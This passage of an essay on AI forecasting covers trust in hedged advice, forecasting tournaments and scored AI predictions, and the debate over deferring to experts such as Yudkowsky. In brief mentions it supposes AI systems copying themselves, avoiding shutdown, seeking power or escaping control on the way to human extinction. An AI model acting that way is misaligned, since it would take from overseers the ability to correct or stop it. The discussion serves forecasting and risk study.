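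Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that giving a range may even make advice more persuasive. In all but one of their studies, participants gave more weight to an adviser's forecast relative to their own when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

Suppose one adviser says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" and another says "there's a 60% chance of rain". They may believe the same thing. Listeners have some reason to prefer the second adviser, because she has told them how unsure she is and they can later check her calibration. But that is no reason to think she knows more about the weather. An expert who wants people to take her doubts seriously would therefore do well to put a number on them.

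A failed replication gives good reason to doubt that experts generally gain influence by sounding unsure. In 2010, Karmarkar and Tormala reported three experiments in which experts became more persuasive by expressing uncertainty, while non-experts became more persuasive by expressing certainty. They suggested that listeners pay more attention when a speaker surprises them. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated one of these experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people and did not find the effect. Certainty made experts slightly more persuasive, by 0.28 standard deviations, and made little difference for non-experts.

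Some listeners may still prefer moderate confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself made high certainty seem appropriate. Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert when their confidence varied, even if it was lower on average. Varied confidence is a sensible thing to look for, because a forecaster who says "5%" on some days and "90%" on others must be using information that distinguishes the days, or at least claiming to, unlike one who says "30%" every day. By the same reasoning, an expert who answers every question with "I don't know" gives you little reason to think she could tell if she did know.

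Most of these experiments involve a single adviser. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) instead reports five experiments on official figures, with 5,780 participants in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the statement. The range barely changed trust in the report's writers, but the statement lowered it from 4.55 to 4.19. In the second experiment, neither format significantly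 reduced trust in the writers.

This is reassuring for honest statisticians, but it doesn't show that readers use ranges well. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers should have been less sure of a figure with a range twice as wide. The range may have done little to reduce their trust partly because they paid little attention to its width.

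Recent evidence from health research is mixed. In 2025, *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reported parallel randomised trials in Norway and the United States on how to present evidence about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made Norwegians trust the information less, but the fall among Americans was much smaller and not statistically significant. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which students trusted cancer researchers more when the researchers pointed out the limits of their own work. When the study was repeated with people recruited in shopping malls, pointing out the limits made the journalists more credible but not the scientists. In another study, a scientist lost trust after calling his own estimate of how many people get long COVID "of limited significance".

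Perhaps that scientist's audience was right to trust the estimate less, since he had told them it was weak. When doubt lowers trust in an experiment, the participants aren't necessarily making a mistake. To show that they are, researchers would need to know how reliable the speaker was, as Sah and colleagues did, and few studies of public trust are designed to reveal this.

### When hedging is cheap

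The experiments on exposed errors also show why an expert might express more doubt than she feels. The advisers who were wrong about people's weights kept more of their credibility if they had sounded unsure. Going by the ratings in the table, an adviser gains 0.33 points by sounding confident when she is right and loses 0.61 when she is wrong. If she cared only about her rating and expected people to check her answers, she should sound confident only when she was at least 65% sure of being right. If she expected nobody to check, she should always sound confident, because participants without feedback rated confident advisers higher. (Participants rated advisers who had been right or wrong five times in a row, so the threshold is only a rough illustration.)

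Hedging can protect a whole institution in the same way. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which a government representative talked about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, and participants then learned that it worked less well than they had heard. Their trust fell, but less so if the representative had expressed uncertainty at the start. This gives officials a good reason to be honest about uncertainty, but officials who only want an excuse ready benefit just as much from hedging.

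Skipper imagines a corrupt politician who wants to help the oil industry and admits that he doesn't know how free education affects public health, hoping that people will then believe him about fossil fuels and the climate. If you suspect this motive, you should ignore his admission, because it no longer suggests that he avoids false statements. If you don't, you have no obvious defence. Skipper thinks that the heuristic is still worth using, since people can exploit other good rules too. For example, an endorsement from other experts is some evidence of expertise, even though a fraud could bribe experts to vouch for him.

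That is a fair reply as long as few people exploit the rule. But the more listeners reward humility, the more reason bluffers have to fake it. In the earlier example, a minister's admission of ignorance about weapons raised your confidence in her "yes" from 62% to 77%, because bluffers made such admissions only a quarter as often as honest ministers. If bluffers learn to admit ignorance as often as honest ministers do, in 40% of cases, your confidence should return to 62%. If they admit it in 80% of cases, the admission becomes evidence of bluffing, and your confidence should be only 57%.

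Tom's 10% is also safe for his reputation. If humanity survives until 2100, he will have been on the right side of 50%, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to criticise him. Ruth, who says 90%, will look foolish if humanity survives. She therefore can't treat Tom's moderate figure as a sign of honesty, though it doesn't suggest he is insincere either, since an honest person could easily hold the same view. On questions with answers that people can check, the Brier score removes the temptation to hedge. A forecaster who is 90% sure but says "60%" should expect a score of 0.18 instead of 0.09, and lower scores are better.

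In *Scientists should stop seeing doubt as a PR liability*, Blastland and Davey Smith (2021) argue that scientists should insist on uncertainty "as a mark of seriousness and honesty". They concede that people with something to sell will imitate this, as defenders of smoking did when they argued that any remaining doubt about lung cancer was a reason not to act. They suggest a useful test, which is whether a person questions only one side. Someone who doubts every study showing harm but never doubts a reassuring one probably has some motive besides humility.

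Ruth should therefore give most weight to admissions that a bluffer would have avoided. Tom risks nothing by saying in general terms that the future is uncertain. But if he worked for an AI company and said publicly that he didn't know whether its safety tests would catch a dangerous model, he might annoy his employer and embarrass his colleagues. Ruth would then have a much better reason to believe him when he told her what the tests had found.

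## Which groups have forecast AI well enough to earn deference?

Ruth would have less need to interpret Tom's admissions if she could look up how well he had forecast AI. Few individuals have a record long enough to be useful, but since 2022 several projects have scored whole groups of forecasters. If Tom belonged to a group that had clearly done better than the rest, Ruth would have a good reason to move towards his view. Knowing whether less certain forecasters did better would also help her decide how to treat his doubts.

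### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments.

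It couldn't wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so for questions about the years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The median forecasts about AI were far apart:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
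| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts were both more alarmed and less certain, since their estimates were higher and nearer 50%. If a result favours those higher estimates, we can't tell whether the experts did better because they were more alarmed or because they were less certain.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants on either side changed their minds, even the most active ones, although they could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced little risk of an embarrassing result. Participants who were very worried about AI gave especially extreme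 forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Some participants gave more mundane explanations in comments on the announcement. One remembered being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction from AI.

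Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the less worried forecasters. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). But as Hadshar points out, superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. A member who shares a group's mistake will predict the group's forecasts very well.

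### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published that September, found that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

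The two groups did differ on AI. These are the probabilities they had given to four results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
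| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on AI, although even they had on average thought these results unlikely. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 respectively. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better forecasts on AI may reflect a general habit of expecting more progress rather than special insight into AI.

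Suppose Ruth at first trusted the two groups equally about AI. The experts gave the four AI results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, she could multiply these ratios and conclude that the evidence favoured the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than expected, and anyone who failed to foresee that was likely to get all four wrong. If she counts them as one result, of average strength, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

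A single surprise can also decide such a comparison. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters said 2.3% and got a Brier score of 0.95, while the experts said 8.6% and got 0.84 (lower is better). The superforecasters would make up the difference if both groups repeated these forecasts for about 17 other events that didn't happen. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and on those the more certain forecaster scores better. The result therefore depends on how many surprises a set of questions happens to contain, and 38 questions are too few to tell whether being less certain improves scores in general.

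Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Even if Tom were a superforecaster, Ruth would do better to defer to his colleagues' median forecast than to his own.

### Why the two camps disagree

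In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI to find out why they disagreed. The participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and they had talked on video calls, so slow comment threads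 are probably not the main reason so few people changed their minds in the tournament.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being. They differed much more about timing. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

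The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The worried group's best questions were mostly about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Progress in many ordinary AI abilities, which is what most forecasting contests measure, would hardly have changed either group's minds.

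Much of the remaining disagreement came from the two groups' different priors, which could lead them to different conclusions even when they accepted the same evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

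### Scores for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, scored a survey in which 421 people had forecast what AI would do in 2025. Most said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecasts were mostly good on benchmarks and worse on AI's effects in the wider world:

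| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
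| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

People who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so short timelines alone were no reason to trust someone's forecasts for the year.

Most of these comparisons measure how far the median was from the truth, and in which direction, but don't test whether less certain people did better. The survey did ask for a few probabilities. Respondents were asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk rating for AI in three areas, and their median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by saying 50% each time. Three questions are too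 few to show that the respondents were overconfident, but the results give no evidence that confidence helped.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies AI security, found that people gave intervals that were too narrow when forecasting AI. This is more direct evidence in favour of less certain forecasters, since his respondents would have done better with wider intervals. But it supports widening the intervals only enough to correct for those errors.

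In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

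His scoring is mostly about direction, but he also checked five of his forecasts against the intervals he had given. Three outcomes fell inside the intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. This is weak evidence of overconfidence. If he meant them as 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

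He explains some of his errors by saying that in early 2025 he didn't know whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that began in 2024 or fall back to the older trend, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. His doubt was reasonable, but neither trend led to the middle figure, so he would have done better to give both outcomes and say how likely he thought each was.

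Todd's results don't show that Ruth should defer to company leaders, although he says that you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. These leaders have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress whatever the evidence, and anyone who always does so will look perceptive when progress is fast. Ruth needs forecasters who would have said something different if AI had been about to slow down, and she can't identify them from 18 months of rapid progress.

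Some forecasters did expect too much. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described extremely rapid progress towards AI far beyond human ability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. The figure depends partly on how they combine the results, since a simple median of the individual predictions for 2025 gives 84%. They preferred the less flattering method, which counts in their favour. On these measures, AI has moved faster than most experts expected but more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

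### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts from that April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as AI on the market that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

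Someone who held the median expert's opinions would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, rather than the even chance this may seem to imply, because they would also think there is a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century.

Nobody can score those dates yet, but one of the panel's shorter-term forecasts soon looked too low. METR measures how long a software task would take a human expert, and records the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

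If the panel's AGI dates err in the same direction, Ruth should move them earlier as well as widen the range. Widening the range equally in both directions would also put more probability on late arrival, and the recent record gives no reason to do that.

Panel members have begun to adjust their views. In the same survey, they rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, as they had nine months earlier. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them. Watching AI improve may have done more to bring the groups' views together than months of argument did in 2022, though the questions in that tournament were about catastrophe rather than importance.

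AI systems are now another source of forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The superforecasters had last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on newer questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a contest with current human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

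These systems may not help much with forecasts of AI. Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If people and machines make the same mistake, their agreement is little extra evidence that a forecast is right. Alexander also reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Much of the argument about extinction involves questions of this kind.

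### From benchmarks to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. There could still be a connection, since luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions and makes a connection harder to detect, and only some of the questions were about AI. But the forecasters' short-term accuracy gives Ruth no reason to prefer either the low estimates or the high ones.

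The long-term estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. A good record on benchmarks wouldn't protect a forecaster from this problem, since few benchmark questions involve probabilities so close to zero.

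Being wrong about the speed of progress matters for risk, but perhaps less than people expect. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. (The initial figures were for extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question didn't specify a cause.) So even superforecasters who became sure of AGI by 2070 would probably still be far less worried than the experts.

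The panel's more recent estimates also depend on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If recent results raise their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, their estimate of catastrophe should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. The new estimate is nearly double the old one but still much closer to Tom's 10% than to Ruth's 90%, and Tom and Ruth are estimating the chance of extinction, which is less likely than a catastrophe of this size.

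More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. That result alone will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has said so, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

Until then, Ruth has some reason to trust AI experts more than superforecasters about how quickly AI will improve over the next few years, and to expect somewhat faster progress than most of them do. This affects only part of Tom's estimate. If he raised his 50% chance that anyone builds an AI capable of causing extinction to 90% because of the record, his total would rise from 10% to 18%. But nobody has a record of forecasting the other part, whether such an AI would cause extinction.

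## Should AI forecasters put expert opinion ahead of their own reasoning?

Ruth can't look up who is best at judging whether a powerful AI would cause human extinction. She could still adopt whatever most experts think, or rely on her own reasoning. In 2017, two writers whom many AI forecasters read disagreed about which to do. Gregory Lewis argued that people should defer to experts on almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to popularise the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, argued against deferring that much in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*.

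### The case for modesty

Lewis thinks your credence should follow an idealised consensus of experts, in which your own opinion counts no more than that of any other equally good judge. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed a particular tree at length. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should say 60%, because over thousands of such trees he would do better by splitting the difference than by always siding with the same person. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too, since he knows just as much as Oliver does about how reliable he and Beatrice are. Adam has examined the leaves and Oliver hasn't, but Adam's 80% already takes the leaves into account, so he would be counting them twice if he also used them as a reason to favour his own answer.

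The argument for deferring gets stronger as more people give opinions. If their errors are independent, averaging 100 people's estimates reduces the typical error by about 90%. But if the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, it reduces the typical error by only about 29%. Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress, which suggests that their errors are correlated and that their consensus is less reliable than that of the same number of independent forecasters.

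Lewis compares a layperson's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have checked the clock, the sundial adds almost no information. If the experts disagree, he thinks you should have little confidence in any answer, even after months of study. If economists were split into two camps, an outsider would barely change his mind on learning that one more amateur had joined one of them, and you should give your own amateur opinion just as little weight.

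People often think they shouldn't defer in a particular case because the experts are biased or have missed an argument. Lewis asks why such people would do better than the experts. If ideology distorts economists' judgement, it probably distorts amateurs' too, and amateurs know less economics. Someone with a new argument can show it to the experts and see whether they change their minds. Lewis accepts that outsiders with bold theories are sometimes right, but in his experience even the best of them are wrong more often than not.

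### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky does defer to some people. His colleague Anna Salamon once advised him to improvise a lesson on how to abandon failing projects and see what happened. She still disagreed with him after hearing his reasons, but he assumed that he was more likely to be right and spent two months writing the lesson, which failed. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them to trust, and he became reluctant to disagree with her, especially once she had heard his reasons. But he rejects deferring this way to people in general without evidence that their judgment is as good.

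Yudkowsky thinks modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. Someone who has practised calibration for years might expect to forecast better than average, but an advocate of modesty will reply that every crackpot also claims to have a superior method. Yudkowsky tests this reasoning by applying it to being awake. If a third of the people who think they are awake are dreaming, and you may consider only that you belong to this group, you should think there is a one in three chance that you are dreaming. That is absurd, because you have much better evidence than your membership of the group. He thinks it is pointless to look for a rule that crackpots can't misuse, because they can misuse any rule.

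Yudkowsky's other objection is about religion. A defender of modesty told him that people should treat every brain as equally likely to find the truth. Yudkowsky asked why the man didn't believe in God, when most people do. "Just no," the man replied. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who says this has already used their own judgement to decide whose opinions count, and might as well use it on other questions.

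Lewis can fairly reply that the example about dreaming refutes a cruder rule than the one he defends. He doesn't think everyone's opinion deserves equal weight, and Oliver would favour Adam if Adam had trained as a botanist. A forecaster can take her own training into account as long as she gives other people credit for theirs.

### Choosing the experts

The objection about religion is harder to answer, because you can't defer to experts without first deciding who they are. Lewis himself gives a difficult case. Suppose someone in the early 1940s had asked whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose the physicists, you had to know that the question was about atomic nuclei, and if you knew that, you already had most of the answer.

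He suggests checking whether specialists who talked to the physicists came to agree with them, and what governments did after hearing from both groups. He also compares experts to scientific instruments. People had to trust their senses to build the first instruments, but now trust many instruments more than their senses. The comparison works well for weather forecasters, because anyone can check their forecasts against the weather. It is much weaker for extinction from AI, where the answer depends almost entirely on which experts are chosen. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. A panel of only people who work full-time on preventing it would probably have given an even higher figure.

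Lewis admits that in hard cases, choosing experts starts to look like ordinary reasoning about the question. As a compromise, he considers using your own judgement to work out which considerations matter and how they fit together, but taking the probabilities from experts. Ruth could decide for herself that extinction requires someone to build a dangerous AI and the AI to escape control, then ask different experts how likely each step is.

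The rest of the dispute is largely about how well people can tell when experts are wrong. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty much more seriously if he saw modest people achieving more than others. Lewis says much the same about people who defy the consensus. In forecasting tournaments, the average forecast usually beats most individuals, which supports Lewis, but some people reliably do better than most others. Modesty is therefore a sensible starting point for someone like Ruth, who has no record of doing so, but she still needs another way to choose which experts to start from.

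### Should Yudkowsky's own forecasts get special weight?

By 2022, Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel agreed that the risk deserved extremely serious attention, but he worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's confidence without knowing about his earlier mistakes.

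Garfinkel gave six examples. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team in a basement building an AI that would rewrite its own code without needing much computing power. He suggested that economic output might then grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more, and AI progress since then has depended on huge amounts of both. The other three examples are more debatable. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky twice put too much faith in arguments for AI risk that had serious gaps, and has never publicly taken this record into account.

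Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a full review would be more favourable to Yudkowsky. This is a serious limitation, because nobody can estimate a forecaster's accuracy from his mistakes alone. Yudkowsky believes events have supported his side of the 2008 debate more than Hanson's, and that he was right early on about how important AI would be. Garfinkel later conceded he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about how much people should defer. He still thinks the examples suggest a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He adds that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have been early only because he was too confident.

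Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a mixed record comes with doing original work in a new field. He thinks most people with cleaner records have them because they never made any big claims. He agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thinks people should correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's outlook a lot of weight. Ngo sees deference mainly as a way to find out which ideas deserve attention, and thinks exact probabilities matter much less.

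Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that probabilities can matter a lot when people choose what to work on. For example, preventing a pandemic from causing extinction will save humanity only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. If the chance that AI destroys humanity is 50%, the work keeps half its value, but if it is 99.99%, the work keeps only one ten-thousandth. Ngo answered that you should divide your resources between a few coherent outlooks and use each share according to its outlook. Then a small change in how much you trust Yudkowsky would change only a small part of what you did.

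Ngo and Garfinkel are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments, and Garfinkel doesn't dispute that. But Ruth needs a probability, and a history of overconfidence is a reason to give Yudkowsky's estimates less weight, even if his ideas are good.

### Broad timelines

Modesty has different consequences when no single expert stands out. In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that because well-informed people have disagreed for so long about when AI will transform the world, nearly everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. To hold a narrow range, you would have to think your peers hardly ever see the question more clearly than you do, but by definition they do about half the time.

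Ord also points out that forecasters who sound confident often have broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, is well known for expecting powerful AI soon. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" summarises this better than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

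Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives it about a one in five chance within five years. People can appear to disagree more than they do because they forecast different milestones and quote different parts of their distributions. Someone who warns that AI could transform the world within three years and someone who says it will probably take at least ten could both hold Ord's distribution.

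One well-informed forecaster replied that deferring to other experts barely changes his view. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. When he takes other people's opinions into account, his distribution gets a little wider and his median a little later, but he also becomes more confident that it could happen very soon. His milestone would probably come before Ord's, which would explain part of the gap between his 50% and Ord's 20%.

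Someone who has already absorbed other people's evidence can reasonably move less toward their view than a newcomer would. But Adam and Beatrice had also heard each other's arguments, and Lewis still wanted them to meet in the middle. The forecaster needs some reason to think he has weighed the arguments better than those who disagree. He could point out that most experts have expected too little progress, but in Epoch AI's survey, people with short timelines made no better forecasts for 2025 than people with long ones.

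### When is someone worth deferring to?

Thomas Larsen, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, thinks that superforecasters' opinions about AI should hardly change anyone's mind. He gives four main grounds for deferring to people:

- They have a good record in exactly the field in question.
- Their field selects strongly for true beliefs, as mathematics does because others can check a proof.
- They keep giving you correct arguments and very few bad ones, so you have reason to trust their conclusions even when you can't follow every step.
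- They are much smarter than you and seem to be honest.

Larsen denies that superforecasters meet any of these conditions on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, and he thinks becoming a superforecaster is a much weaker test than becoming a mathematician. The few he has talked to about AI seemed smart but not very knowledgeable, and relied on points such as how rarely new technologies cause extinction. Their general intelligence gives him no more reason to defer to them than to someone with a perfect score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

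One critic called part of Larsen's argument circular. Larsen rejects the superforecasters' reasoning because it fails his own standards for reasoning about AI, and those standards are part of what they disagree about. He admits relying on his own views but denies that this makes the argument circular, since anyone who defers to people because they argue well has to judge their arguments. He thinks the real dispute is whether AI is more like a new intelligent species or just another new technology.

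The charge is fair against the third ground, since a superforecaster who thinks AI is an ordinary technology could dismiss Larsen's arguments in the same way. It doesn't affect the first ground, because superforecasters' benchmark forecasts were too low whatever anyone thinks of their reasoning. But those forecasts were about the speed of progress, and the critic points out that the danger also depends on regulation and on how people adopt AI, and that no expert has a proven record on all three. If superforecasters fail to meet Larsen's conditions, Ruth has a reason to ignore them, but no reason to think that her own judgement is any better.

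She can make the third ground fairer by testing people on facts that both sides accept, such as how current AI systems work. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, has published 17 superforecasters' reviews of a report on AI risk, so she can at least read some of their arguments.

### What to publish

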